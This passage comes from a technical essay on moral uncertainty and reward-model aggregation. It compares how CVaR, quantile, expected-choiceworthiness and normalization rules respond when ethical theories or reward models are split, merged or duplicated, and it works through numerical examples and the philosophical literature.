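Financial mathematicians have several names for this property, including *dilatation monotonicity*. In *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures*, Rahsepar and Xanthos (2020) divide the possible outcomes into groups and replace each outcome with its group's probability-weighted average. This operation, a conditional expectation, is the same as merging versions of a view. They call a risk measure dilatation monotone if the replacement never increases the measured risk, and trace the idea to a general belief that "balancing out should never increase the involved risk". Higher risk corresponds to a lower score here, so merging never lowers an aggregate that has this property.

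Mao and Wang (2019), in *Risk Aversion in Regulatory Capital Principles*, prove that this is equivalent to other common notions of risk aversion for a broad class of risk measures. Measures in this class respond in the right direction when every outcome improves, and they shift by exactly a constant when every outcome shifts by that constant. One of the equivalent notions is a dislike of *mean-preserving spreads*, which make outcomes more dispersed without changing their average. CVaR satisfies these notions of risk aversion, but the quantile doesn't. The theorem assumes a probability space that can be subdivided indefinitely, unlike a list of five models. The four-step proof doesn't need that assumption.

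CVaR belongs to a family that financial mathematicians call *coherent* risk measures. In terms of scores, Acerbi and Tasche list four conditions for coherence:

- Scores that are all at least zero never produce an aggregate below zero.
- Adding two sets of scores gives an aggregate at least as high as the sum of their separate aggregates.
- Multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the aggregate by that number.
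- Adding a constant to every score adds it to the aggregate.

Coherence alone does not guarantee that merging won't lower the result. A rule that returns the deontological model's score satisfies all four conditions, yet merging that model with a lower-scoring one would lower the result. The missing condition is *law invariance*, meaning that the aggregate depends only on how much weight falls on each score, not on which view gave it. *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (2026) lists law-invariant coherent measures among those that respect mean-preserving contractions, under standard technical conditions.

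A developer who wants this behaviour can use more than CVaR at a single level. Mao and Wang show that every measure in their class with the property comes from combining CVaRs at different levels, with adjustments. One simple rule adds 3 to CVaR at α = 0.1, then takes the lower of that sum and CVaR at α = 0.5. In the example, the rule gives 5.6 before the split and 4 after it. It allows some strong dissent from a small minority, up to a limit the developer chooses.

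### Why the quantile has no fixed direction

If a split preserves the view's average score and moves some of its weight to a higher score, it must also move some to a lower score. Whether the quantile moves down with the lower part or up with the upper part depends on how much weight ends up below the view's old score.

Suppose the view being split was the only one at the quantile. Let B be the weight of other views with lower scores, and d the weight of the new versions that score below their parent. If B + d is at least α, the quantile falls. If B + d is less than α, the quantile rises, unless one of the versions has the same score as the parent. In the example, B is 0 and d is 0.1, so the quantile rises at α = 0.2 and falls at α = 0.1. An even split into two versions with credence 0.2 each, scoring 4 and 6, would lower the quantile to 4 at α = 0.2.

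If the strict version scored the response −2 instead of 1, the lenient version would have to score it 7.33 to keep the view's average at 5. The quantile would then rise to 7.33, while CVaR would fall to 2.67. With the average held fixed, a more severe objection from a small enough minority can therefore lead to a higher reward under the quantile rule, because the lenient majority's score has to rise to compensate. A developer who uses a quantile as a safeguard would probably not expect this.

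### When the versions nearly agree

Splitting a view can have a large effect only if some version's score is far from the parent's. If every version scores a response within δ of its parent's score, and the view's total credence stays the same, the quantile and CVaR each move by at most δ.

The proof is the same as for a near-duplicate that shares its original's weight, with the parent's score in place of the original's. The parent's score need not be the average of its versions' scores, so the proof also covers a parent model that the developer trained separately.

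In the example, δ is 4 because the strict version scores 1 and its parent scored 5. Both rules move by 1.33 at α = 0.2 but fall by the full 4 at α = 0.1.

A developer can use the bound to check whether a split could reverse a choice. If δ covers both responses and their quantiles differ by more than 2δ, the split cannot change their order. For CVaR, a gap of more than δ is enough when the parent's score is the average of its versions' scores, because the split can then only lower both values. The developer needs to estimate δ for the kind of response being compared, because versions that agree closely on one kind may differ widely on another.

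CVaR has a further bound that depends on the dissenting version's credence. Let D be the sum of each lower-scoring version's credence times its distance below the parent. If the parent's score is the average, the two sides in step 1 can differ by at most D, so CVaR can fall by at most D/α. In the example, D is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the limit is 2.

No similar bound holds for the quantile. Suppose one view has credence 0.19 and scores a response 0, a second has credence 0.4 and scores it 5, and the rest score it 8. At α = 0.2, the quantile is 5. The second view can be split into a version with credence 0.02 that scores the response 1 and a version with credence 0.38 that scores it 5.21, which preserves the view's average score. The two lowest scores then have a combined weight of 0.21, so the quantile drops from 5 to 1. CVaR drops from 0.25 to 0.05.

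### Three ways to merge versions

Merging undoes a split only if the merged score is the right one, and a developer has several ways to produce it.

The theorem assumes a credence-weighted average, which keeps the expected score the same and never lowers CVaR. An unweighted average of the strict and lenient versions' scores would be 3.67 instead of 5, which would lower the overall expected score from 6.8 to 6.27.

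Taking the lowest score is more cautious. In the example, the merged view would score the response 1 with the full credence of 0.4, which includes the lenient version's share. No version scores lower than the merged view, so this method can never raise the mean, the quantile or CVaR. As with taking the minimum over a whole list, one faulty model can determine the result.

A third method is to train a single new model. Labellers apply the different versions, and the developer fits one Bradley-Terry model to all their judgments without recording which version each labeller applied. This resembles ordinary training on human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism, although in practice they may differ in values as well as expertise.

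As a rough illustration, suppose the scores are Bradley-Terry scores, a quarter of the judgments come from the strict version, and labellers compare the response only with a reference that both versions score 5. Labellers applying the strict version prefer the response about 1.8% of the time, and those applying the lenient version about 79.1%. Overall, labellers prefer it 59.8% of the time, which corresponds to a score 0.40 above the reference. The pooled model therefore gives the response 5.40, although the average of the versions' scores is 5.

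| Treatment of the view | Merged score | Mean | Quantile, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions kept separate | none | 6.80 | 6.33 | 3.67 |
| Credence-weighted average | 5 | 6.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 5.20 | 1 | 1 |
| One model on pooled judgments | 5.40 | 6.96 | 5.40 | 5.40 |

No merged score could reproduce the whole first row. It would have to be 5 to preserve the mean, 6.33 to preserve the quantile and 3.67 to preserve CVaR.

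### What pooled comparisons cannot recover

Procaccia and colleagues proved that, in general, neither more data nor a better algorithm can remove a gap like the one between 5.40 and 5. For any algorithm that learns from pooled pairwise comparisons, there are populations for which its scores are arbitrarily far from the population's average scores, even if the algorithm sees unlimited data and one ignores any constant added to all its scores.

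Their proof needs only two responses, a and b, and two equally common types of annotator. In one population, both types score b higher than a by ln 2, or about 0.69. Each then prefers a one third of the time. In another population, one type scores b far above a and the other scores it slightly below. Procaccia and colleagues choose the numbers so that the pooled comparisons still favour a exactly one third of the time. A parameter κ controls the first type's enthusiasm:

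| Population | Lead of b, first type | Lead of b, second type | Pooled choices of a | Average lead of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types alike | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1/3 | 0.69 |
| Divided, κ = 1,000 | 6.91 | −0.69 | 1/3 | 3.11 |
| Divided, κ = 1,000,000 | 13.82 | −0.69 | 1/3 | 6.56 |

An algorithm that receives identical data from all three populations must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about at least two. The error grows without bound as κ increases. Once an annotator is almost certain to choose b, a stronger preference for b hardly changes their choices.

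Pooling also obscures how severe an objection is. If the strict version in the earlier example scored the response −100 instead of 1, and the lenient version stayed the same, the view's average score would fall from 5 to −20.25. The pooled model's score would fall only from 5.40 to 5.38, because the strict version already rejected the response almost every time.

The theorem does not show that pooling always fails badly. Procaccia and colleagues note that earlier positive results remain valid when there are enough alternatives to identify the underlying mixture. A developer who designs the labelling can also avoid the problem by recording which principle each judgment was based on. The developer can then train a separate model for each principle, put the models' scores on a common scale and average them.

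The pooled model learns something closer to how often a response wins than to its average score across the views. Procaccia and colleagues, building on earlier work, show that the standard regularized method ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the data, which voting theorists call the Borda count. In one of their examples with three groups of annotators, response a has the highest win total, 1.59 against 1.50 for b. Adding an exact duplicate of a third response, c, puts b ahead by 2.14 to 2.04. The weighted average of the groups' scores favours a in both cases. A merged model trained this way can therefore change depending on which responses labellers see.

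Sometimes no single score can match the pooled choices. Suppose three equally weighted principles rank three responses a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three rank a above b, two rank b above c, and two rank c above a, so no single score can match all three majorities. Dong (2026) shows in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a more detailed internal representation of the responses reduces one source of error but can increase another by exposing more comparisons that no single score can rank consistently.

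Researchers are working on ways to learn average preferences from mixed populations. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) targets users' average utility and points out that, for linear utilities, two reward functions that differ only in scale lead to the same range of trained policies. The developer can compensate for the scale by adjusting the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. This helps when the merged reward is the only one, but it is not enough when its score goes into a quantile or CVaR alongside other views, because its scale and zero point then affect which views count as the worst-scoring.

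### How merging principles can hide a severe objection

The most worrying case for a developer is probably merging principles that usually agree. Suppose an employee has asked an assistant to keep an illness secret, and the employer asks the assistant whether the employee is ill. The assistant can either lie to protect the secret or decline to answer.

The developer has three deontological models, each with credence 0.1. "Do not lie" scores the lie −8, "keep your promises" scores it 7, and "respect confidences" scores it 10. The remaining views, with a combined credence of 0.7, score it 7. Every view scores declining to answer 2. With α at 0.2 and the principles kept separate, CVaR for the lie is (0.1 × (−8) + 0.1 × 7)/0.2, or −0.5, so declining to answer wins.

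If the developer averages the three principles into one deontological model, that model scores the lie 3. This raises the lie's CVaR to 3, so the lie is selected. The credences and moral judgments are unchanged, and the lie's expected score is 5.8 before and after the merger. But the merged model would also give 3 to a response that each of the three principles scored 3. After the merger, no choice of α can distinguish that mildly acceptable response from one that a principle condemns.

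When one of k equally weighted principles gives an option a lower score than the others do, averaging divides the gap by k. With twelve principles, as many as Williams combined, an objection 12 points below the others' scores would lower the merged score by one point. The more principles developers merge to simplify a list, the more likely they are therefore to lose a lone objection.

Taking the lowest score would preserve the strong objection to the lie but overstate the credence behind it. The merged model would score the lie −8 with a credence of 0.3, although only one principle, with a credence of 0.1, scores it that low. Training the merged model on pooled comparisons between the two responses, with equal numbers from each principle, would give the lie about 2.68, just ahead of declining to answer. The lie wins almost every comparison under two of the principles and almost none under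 the third, so the model learns little more than that the lie wins about two-thirds of the time. A far lower score from "do not lie" would barely change this result.

Averaging has the opposite effect here under the quantile rule. When the principles are separate, the quantile for the lie is 7, because the objection carries only 0.1 of the weight and α is 0.2. Merging them lowers the quantile to 3, because the merged score includes part of the objection, which had not affected the quantile before. The lie still wins by 3 to 2.

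## Calculation: how maximizing expected choiceworthiness responds to the same changes

In the examples above, splitting and merging theories often changed the quantile and CVaR, but the expected score did not change as long as the developer conserved credence and merged scores by credence-weighted averages. MEC ranks options by expected score, so it would have selected the same option each time.

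One line of algebra explains why. Suppose a view has credence p and gives an option the score m. A developer splits it into k versions with credences p₁, …, pₖ, which sum to p, and scores x₁, …, xₖ. If m is the credence-weighted mean of the versions' scores, then

p₁x₁ + … + pₖxₖ = pm

The left side is what the versions add to the option's expected choiceworthiness, and the right side is what their parent added. No other term in the sum changes, so each option's total stays the same.

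The expected score doesn't depend on how far apart the versions' scores are, as long as their weighted mean stays the same. In the earlier example, the strict version had credence 0.1 and the lenient one 0.3. If they scored the response −100 and 40, their weighted mean would still be 5 and the expected score would still be 6.8, but CVaR at α = 0.2 would fall from 5 to −46.

The algebra relies on three conditions: the versions' credences add up to their parent's credence, all the scores use the same unit, and the parent's score is the weighted mean of its versions' scores. The scores don't need a common zero point, although they would for a quantile or CVaR.

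Errors in the parent's score matter less than violations of the other conditions. If that score is off by e, expected choiceworthiness is off by pe, where p is the credence in the parent theory. The model trained on pooled judgments scored the response 5.40 instead of 5, and with a credence of 0.4 this moved the expected score by only 0.16. If the scores of two responses are off by the same amount, the error doesn't affect how they rank against each other under MEC.

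A merged score can also go out of date. If the developer later decides that the strict and lenient versions are equally credible, a merged model trained on the old proportions will still return 5 instead of 3.67 until the developer rebuilds it.

### Credence assigned by counting

Suppose a developer gives utilitarianism and deontology 50% credence each. The developer then lists three kinds of utilitarianism next to one entry for deontology and, having no firm opinion about the entries, gives each the same credence. Utilitarianism now has 75% and deontology 25%, although the developer has learned nothing that favours utilitarianism. Experiments suggest that people make a similar mistake when they assign probabilities to the items on a list.

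This can reverse a choice. If every kind of utilitarianism scores response A 2 points above response B, and deontology scores B 3 points above A, then B leads by 0.5 at 50/50 and A leads by 0.75 at 75/25. With k utilitarian entries, A wins whenever 2k is greater than 3. MEC's formula is the same throughout, but the credences that go into it are wrong.

An equally weighted sum of reward models makes this mistake. In the earlier example, with one model each for the utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical views, the equally weighted mean is 5.33 for A and 4.67 for B. Adding a second deontological model changes the means to 4.25 for A and 4.5 for B, so B is now preferred.

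On the same scores, copying the utilitarian model reversed the lower quantile's choice but copying the deontological model did not, which is the opposite of what happened under maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Anyone checking a list of models for harmful duplicates therefore needs to know which rule will combine the scores.

The mean is less sensitive than CVaR to any single addition. It equals CVaR at α = 1, so the earlier bound becomes R/(n + 1). For twelve models on a scale from 0 to 10, adding a thirteenth can move the mean by at most 0.77, compared with 2.31 for CVaR at α = 1/3. But the effect accumulates, and with enough copies of one model, the mean approaches that model's score.

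With a plain sum, each added model also increases the total reward during training, so any fixed penalty for straying from the starting model has relatively less effect. Dividing the sum by the number of models corrects this, but a duplicated view still gets extra weight.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that, for a class of rules, letting credences vary with context can override a ranking on which all the theories agree. Under MEC, this could happen only if the two options were evaluated using different credences.

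### Giving each theory an equal say

The requirement of a shared unit causes more trouble, because many pairs of ethical theories don't seem to have one. One response is to construct a unit from the scores themselves. *Variance voting* rescales each theory's scores so that they have the same variance across the options, and then applies MEC:

V(a) = C₁(W₁(a) − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + Cₙ(Wₙ(a) − μₙ)/σₙ

Here μᵢ is the mean of theory i's scores over the options and σᵢ is their standard deviation. The rescaled numbers are z-scores. A developer does much the same thing when standardizing each reward model's scores over a batch of responses before adding them up.

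The rationale is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions, a principle called "equal say". Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) give two arguments in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* that variance is the right quantity to equalize.

One argument for equalizing variance starts from a theory that scores every option the same, which has no influence on the choice. It measures any other theory's influence by the distance from its list of scores to the nearest list of identical scores. With straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. Other distance measures lead to different conclusions. If distance is the largest single difference between the lists, the argument supports equalizing the range, and if it is the sum of the absolute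 differences, the argument supports equalizing the average distance from the median.

Their other argument is based on voting power. A tiny increase in credence in a theory should improve the expected outcome, as judged by that theory, by the same amount for every theory. They prove that only variance normalization achieves this.

The two main statements of the proposal differ on which options to normalize over. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour normalizing within each decision, because nobody could work out the variance over all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour normalizing across all decisions. They argue that normalizing within each decision would mean that a choice about lying could not matter more according to Kantianism than according to utilitarianism. For reward models, the first approach standardizes scores separately for each prompt, and the second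 standardizes them over the whole training set.

### Normalizing before or after merging

Unlike MEC, variance voting can give a different result when a theory is split. Suppose a government can tighten its animal-welfare rules for farms (A), leave them unchanged (B) or relax them (C). An adviser has a credence of 0.3 in a utilitarianism that counts all animals, 0.3 in one that counts only humans, and 0.4 in a libertarian view concerned with farmers' freedom.

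| View | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, all animals | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Utilitarian, humans only | 0.3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Libertarian | 0.4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The two utilitarian versions share a unit because they agree about human welfare. MacAskill and colleagues use this kind of pair as an example of an obvious comparison between theories. Nothing connects that unit to the libertarian theory's unit, so the adviser normalizes.

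If the adviser averages the utilitarian versions first, their combined scores are 1, 0 and −1, with a credence of 0.6. These scores already have the same variance as the libertarian ones. A has the highest expected choiceworthiness, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

If the adviser normalizes each version separately, the scores of 3, 0 and −3 become 1, 0 and −1. The two utilitarian versions then cancel exactly, so the libertarian view determines the choice, which is C.

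A further possibility is to rescale the utilitarian versions together, so that the variance of all six of their scores matches the libertarian variance. Both versions then shrink by the same factor, 0.45, which preserves the comparison between them. C wins again, but more narrowly. The table gives the results in libertarian units:

| Method | Utilitarian contribution to A | Total for A | Total for C | Choice |
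|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the versions, then normalize | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 | A |
| Normalize each version separately | 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 | C |
| Normalize the versions as a group | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.13 | C |

Averaging first helps A because disagreement between the versions makes their average less spread out, and normalization then scales that average back up. The group method avoids this scaling. The six scores have a variance of 3.33, with 0.67 from the average scores and 2.67 from disagreement between the versions. Splitting a view therefore reduces its influence under the group method, even if its credence and average scores stay the same.

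Averaging first can also make the decision change abruptly after a small change in scores. If the humans-only scores were −2.98, 0 and 2.98, the averages would be 0.01, 0 and −0.01. Normalization would rescale these to 1, 0 and −1, and A would win. If the humans-only scores were −3, 0 and 3, every average would be zero, so the utilitarian views would have no influence and C would win.

Ecoffet and Lehman recommend the averaging method for reinforcement learning. Following earlier work by MacAskill, they suggest combining all comparable theories into one "virtual" theory before dealing with the rest. MacAskill and colleagues later rejected this kind of procedure in chapter 4 of their book.

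Their counterexample has three options, X, Y and Z. A theory with credence 4/9 ranks X above Y above Z but doesn't score them. Two other theories share a unit: one, with credence 2/9, scores the options 20, 10 and 0, and the other, with credence 3/9, scores them 0, 10 and 20. Merging these two theories first gives a combined theory that has credence 5/9 and ranks Z highest, so Z wins. If the decision-maker then loses all confidence in the theory with credence 2/9, the remaining credences become 4/7 and 3/7, and X wins, even though the rejected theory ranked X first.

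MacAskill and colleagues therefore "very tentatively" endorse the group method, with evenly spaced scores for theories that only rank options. This method chooses X both before and after the change in credence.

Duplicates can still change the group method's result. If every version counts equally in the group's variance, listing the humans-only version six times lowers that variance from 3.33 to 1.43, even if the six entries divide its credence of 0.3 among them. A then wins, 0.01 to −0.01. Weighting each version by its credence when computing the variance removes the effect of exact copies, but not the effect of splitting a version into ones that differ.

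### Other normalizations have similar trouble

Lockhart's range rule gives the same two answers when the adviser averages first or normalizes separately. All the lists in the farming example have the same shape, so equalizing their ranges also equalizes their variances.

Critics have attacked the range rule on other grounds. Andrew Sepielli called it arbitrary and asked why one should equalize the gap between the best and the worst rather than, say, between the mean and the best. MacAskill and colleagues object that it gives too much influence to theories that sort options into two groups. They imagine someone with 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the two theories' ranges across all decisions are equal, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian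 one. The person must then refuse to lie to a murderer at the door, even to save their family.

Another proposal gives each theory a fixed total to distribute. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, divides a theory's scores, none of which may be negative, by their sum. The result also depends on whether a theory's versions are averaged before or after normalizing. Suppose one version scores two options 90 and 10, and an equally credible version scores them 1 and 4. With a fixed total of 100, averaging first gives the options 86.7 and 13.3, while normalizing first gives them 55 and 45.

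Leicht discusses a case in which individuating theories differently is part of the remedy. Theory C counts everyone's welfare, and theory C′ does the same but adds extra reasons to help one's family. C′ seems to have more at stake, but it can't assign more points because the total is fixed. Leicht proposes splitting C′ into C and a separate theory D, which contains only the family reasons, and listing those two instead.

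The credences then have to change too. Under ordinary MEC, equal credence in C and C′ gives an option its score on C plus half its score on D. Getting the same ranking from C and D requires a credence of 2/3 in C and 1/3 in D. If the credences stay at one half each, the family reasons count for twice as much as they should.

Every method that normalizes by variance also depends on which options are available. In simulated trolley problems, Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents that could let a trolley hit several people or divert it towards one. They then added a "doomsday" option that harmed far more people and scored lowest under both utilitarianism and deontology. The agents never chose it, but adding it often made them do nothing instead of diverting the trolley. The new option increased the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological ones, so normalization shrank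 the utilitarian advantage of diverting.

Listing the same option twice can have a similar effect. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories that each have a variance of 54 over four options. When one option is listed twice, the variances rise to 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence. They solve this by giving every option a measure, a size that is split whenever the option is split. Under MEC, credence is split in the same way when a theory is split. A developer who standardizes scores over a batch of responses may need both safeguards, since there can be near-duplicates among the responses and among the models.

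There is also an argument against normalizing at all. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, describes someone who finds two theories equally credible and expects to hear a new argument for one of them. Suppose the new argument will raise their credence in that theory to 0.6. They will then choose between two options. The first is worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and the second is worth 4 on both.

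With only two options, normalizing within the decision makes the gap between them the same size on each theory, so the choice always follows the theory with more credence. The person therefore takes the option worth 5 on the theory the argument favours and 1 on the other. The argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring whichever theory is true, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on both theories. Always taking the other option would be worth 4 on both. Gustafsson argues that variance normalization and several other methods that avoid comparing theories' units share this problem.

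### No cautious rule can ignore every split

When theories share a unit and a family's total credence is conserved, disagreement within the family doesn't affect MEC, because only the family's average score matters. Such disagreement can affect CVaR and the quantile, because a version that scores an option very low may enter or leave the worst-scoring share. Switching to a different cautious rule would not remove this sensitivity.

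Any rule that meets two conditions must return the expected score, as MEC does. The first, which all the rules discussed here meet, is that the rule returns the score s whenever every view gives a response s. The second is that its result never changes when someone merges views at their credence-weighted average. Merging all the views leaves a single view with a credence of 1, whose score is the expected score over the original list. The rule returns that score for the merged view by the first condition, and so for the original list by the second.

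Rules that limit the influence of extreme views can also depend on how theories are individuated. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, worry that a theory with low credence can dominate MEC by assigning enormous scores. They propose choosing the option with the highest median, or the highest mean after trimming the extremes. Suppose a view with credence 0.6 scores an option 5 and the remaining views score it 8. The median is 5. If we split the first view into two equally credible versions that score the option 0 and 10, the median rises to 8, while the expected score stays at 6.2.

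A developer could compromise by averaging within families and applying CVaR across them. Conserved splits inside a family would then have no effect, but the boundaries between families would matter a great deal. In the case of the employee's illness, this method would choose the lie if "do not lie" belonged to the same family as the other two deontological principles, but not if it formed its own family.

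The table compares the rules for a single response. It assumes a common scale, a rank method for the quantile, and parent scores equal to the average of their versions' scores. This average is weighted by credence under credence weighting and unweighted under equal weighting, which also counts each version as a full extra model. R is the range of the scores, and n is the number of models before copying.

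| Rule | Exact copy | Splitting a view | Coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weighting | Moves towards the copied score, by at most R/(n + 1) | Moves towards the view's score | Moves away from the merged views' average |
| MEC | No change | No change | No change |
| Minimum | No change | Never rises | Never falls |
| Quantile, equal weighting | Can rise or fall, at most to the next score in the list | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
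| Quantile, credence weighting | No change | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| CVaR, equal weighting | Can rise or fall, by at most R/(α(n + 1)) | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| CVaR, credence weighting | No change | Never rises | Never falls |

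## Argument from cases: when should a decision rule depend on how theories are counted?

When a developer splits a view into versions that disagree, CVaR and the lower quantile can both change their choice even if the versions' credences add up to the original view's credence, while MEC's choice stays the same. Whether this counts against the cautious rules is an ethical question. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in connection with *My Favourite Theory*, a simpler rule on which you follow whichever theory you have the most credence in.

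Gustafsson observes that many people already handle moral doubt this way. They call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to live by that theory. The rule also doesn't require comparing one theory's units with another's. But its advice depends on what counts as a single theory.

### Sophie's two utilitarianisms

MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten (A) or refrain (B). She has 60% credence in hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires A, and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, which forbids it. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose A. She then realizes that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different theories, each with 30% credence. Both still require A, but the non-consequentialist theory is now her favourite, so under the same rule she should choose B.

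Nothing Sophie learned bears on whether to kill the one person. The two utilitarian theories differ on other questions, and her total credence in theories that favour A is still 60%. If a decision rule's recommendation reverses in such a case, the reversal comes from how she labels the theories.

With credence weighting, the lower quantile and CVaR pass this test. Suppose that non-consequentialism scores A at −10 and B at 4, both utilitarian theories score A at 10 and B at 0, and α is 0.3. Both rules then give A −10 and B 0, whether Sophie lists one utilitarian theory or two. They favour B because A scores very low under non-consequentialism, and her 40% credence in that theory is greater than α.

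With equal weighting, the quantile fails the test once there are four theories. One non-consequentialist model among two or three still has at least 0.3 of the weight, but if Sophie lists a third kind of utilitarianism, that model's share falls to a quarter and A wins by 10 to 0.

### Choosing the option most likely to be right

One obvious fix is to add up credence behind options instead of theories. Under *My Favourite Option*, people should choose the option that is most likely to be permissible. Sophie's 60% then counts in favour of A however she divides it. MacAskill and colleagues agree that this rule doesn't depend on how theories are individuated, but they reject it because it doesn't account for how much is at stake.

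In the case of Susan's drug, for example, My Favourite Option never recommends splitting the vial between the two patients. Splitting is slightly wrong on each view, so it has no chance of being right, even though it is the only option that doesn't risk a grave wrong.

Like My Favourite Option, the lower quantile adds up credence without regard to how views are labelled. A response's lower quantile reaches a pass mark c exactly when the views scoring it below c together have less than α of the credence. The quantile therefore tests whether a response is good enough, whereas My Favourite Option tests whether it is best.

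That difference avoids one of the problems with My Favourite Option. If three equally credible theories rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, My Favourite Option prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Someone who follows it might pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with, which philosophers call a *value pump*. A quantile can't produce such a cycle as long as the views and their scores stay fixed, because it gives each option a single number.

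But cautious rules can fail to give the sensible answer in Susan's case. On the welfare figures, treating only the human is worth 50 whichever view is right, while splitting the drug is worth 49 or 98, depending on which view is right. The minimum, the quantile at 0.3 and CVaR at 0.3 all favour treating only the human. CVaR favours splitting the drug only when α is above about 0.51.

This changes if we set each view's zero at its best available option. Treating only the human then scores 0 or −50, and splitting scores −1 or −2, so all three rules recommend splitting. Someone who wants a cautious rule to prevent grave wrongs has to measure how far each option falls short of the best one, which raw welfare totals do not do.

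### When two theories count as one

Defenders of My Favourite Theory could instead say how to individuate theories, as Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman did in a 2014 article. Under their principle, two theories count as one exactly when you are certain that their prescriptions will agree in every choice you ever face. Sophie's two utilitarianisms therefore count as one only if she is certain that they will never disagree about a choice she faces.

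MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves real people with tiny credences in every theory, including their favourite. They describe Tracy, who must choose between a larger total benefit distributed unequally (A) and a slightly smaller one distributed equally (B). She is almost certain of prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but she doesn't know how much more. She has 1% credence in each of 98 possible weightings and 2% credence in utilitarianism.

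All 98 versions recommend B. They disagree only in rare cases, but Gustafsson and Torpman's principle still counts them as separate theories. Utilitarianism is therefore Tracy's favourite theory, and she must choose A despite being 98% confident that A is wrong.

Gustafsson answers that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. One is that people should do what is most likely to be right. This is My Favourite Option, which leads to cycles. The other is that the prioritarian versions belong together, but then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. A weaker idea, that a theory with minuscule credence shouldn't determine the choice, leads to the same kind of cycles, though less often.

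Gustafsson also considers the complaint that the rule is biased against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact prioritarian weighting. He replies that arbitrariness is a drawback in a theory, so the bias may be justified. This is the weakest part of his reply, because Tracy's credences should already reflect how arbitrary she finds each version, and she still has 98% credence in prioritarianism as a whole. Penalizing prioritarianism again for having many versions counts the same drawback twice.

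Rules that use a common scale avoid Gustafsson's dilemma. They can add up the credence of the 98 versions without producing cycles, and we don't first have to decide whether the versions form one theory. In Tracy's case, suppose utilitarianism scores A at 7 and B at 6, every prioritarian version scores A at 2 and B at 6, and α is 0.3. The last column shows the results if her confidence is reversed, with 98% in utilitarianism and the other 2% divided equally among the prioritarian versions.

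| Rule | Tracy, 98% prioritarian | Reversed, 98% utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | A | A |
| Quantile or CVaR, equal weighting of 99 models | B | B |
| Quantile or CVaR, credence weighting | B | A |

A view with many versions loses influence under My Favourite Theory and gains it under equal weighting. Equal weighting gives a sensible answer for Tracy only because her credences happen to be nearly equal. Of these rules, only the credence-weighted ones respond to the change in her beliefs.

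### Agreement about what to do is not enough

Gustafsson and Torpman's principle would be a poor test for redundant reward models. My Favourite Theory uses only a theory's prescriptions, so theories that always prescribe the same actions are interchangeable under it. A quantile and CVaR also use the sizes of the scores, so reward models that always prescribe the same actions may not be interchangeable.

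Suppose a user asks whether to break a promise to a friend to do more good elsewhere. Response A encourages breaking the promise, and response B encourages keeping it. A utilitarian model with credence 0.7 scores A at 8 and B at 1. Two Kantian models rank every pair of responses the same way, but one treats broken promises as minor wrongs and the other treats them as grave wrongs. Both score B at 3. The mild model scores A at 2, and the severe model scores A at −9.

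Under Gustafsson and Torpman's principle, the Kantian models count as one theory, so a developer who followed it would keep only one of them, either the mild or the severe, and give it the whole Kantian credence of 0.3. With α at 0.2, B scores 1 under both cautious rules whichever models the developer keeps. A scores 2 under both rules if the developer keeps the mild model, so both choose A, and −9 if the developer keeps the severe one, so both choose B. If the developer keeps both models, with credence 0.15 each, A's quantile is 2 but its CVaR is −6.25, so the quantile rule chooses A and CVaR chooses B.

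For these rules, two models count as one only if they give nearly the same scores on the common scale. Scores that match only after a change of unit aren't enough, because on a fixed scale, a model whose scores are ten times larger represents a different opinion about how much is at stake. A developer checking for duplicates should therefore compare scores as well as rankings.

### Grouping theories that share a scale

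Christian Tarsney stated another proposal, *Coarse-Grained My Favourite Theory*, in a 2017 dissertation. It groups theories whose values are comparable, maximizes expected choiceworthiness within each group, and follows the group with the most credence. If Tracy's 98 versions of prioritarianism are comparable, their group has 98% credence and she chooses B.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by supposing that none of Tracy's theories are comparable with one another. Each theory is then its own group, and the rule again follows utilitarianism, which has 2% of Tracy's credence. Such incomparability is possible. Two prioritarians may agree that a benefit to a poor person counts for twice as much as the same benefit to a rich person, but disagree about whether the poor person's benefit counts double or the rich person's counts half. Their theories lead to the same choices but have no obvious common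 unit.

The groups also do not match the familiar names of theories. Gustafsson, citing John Broome, notes that equating a unit of total welfare with a unit of average welfare would give average utilitarianism almost no influence in most choices. In a population of 1,000, giving one person an extra unit of welfare raises the total by 1 and the average by 0.001. Total and average utilitarianism might therefore belong in separate groups, although both are called utilitarianism.

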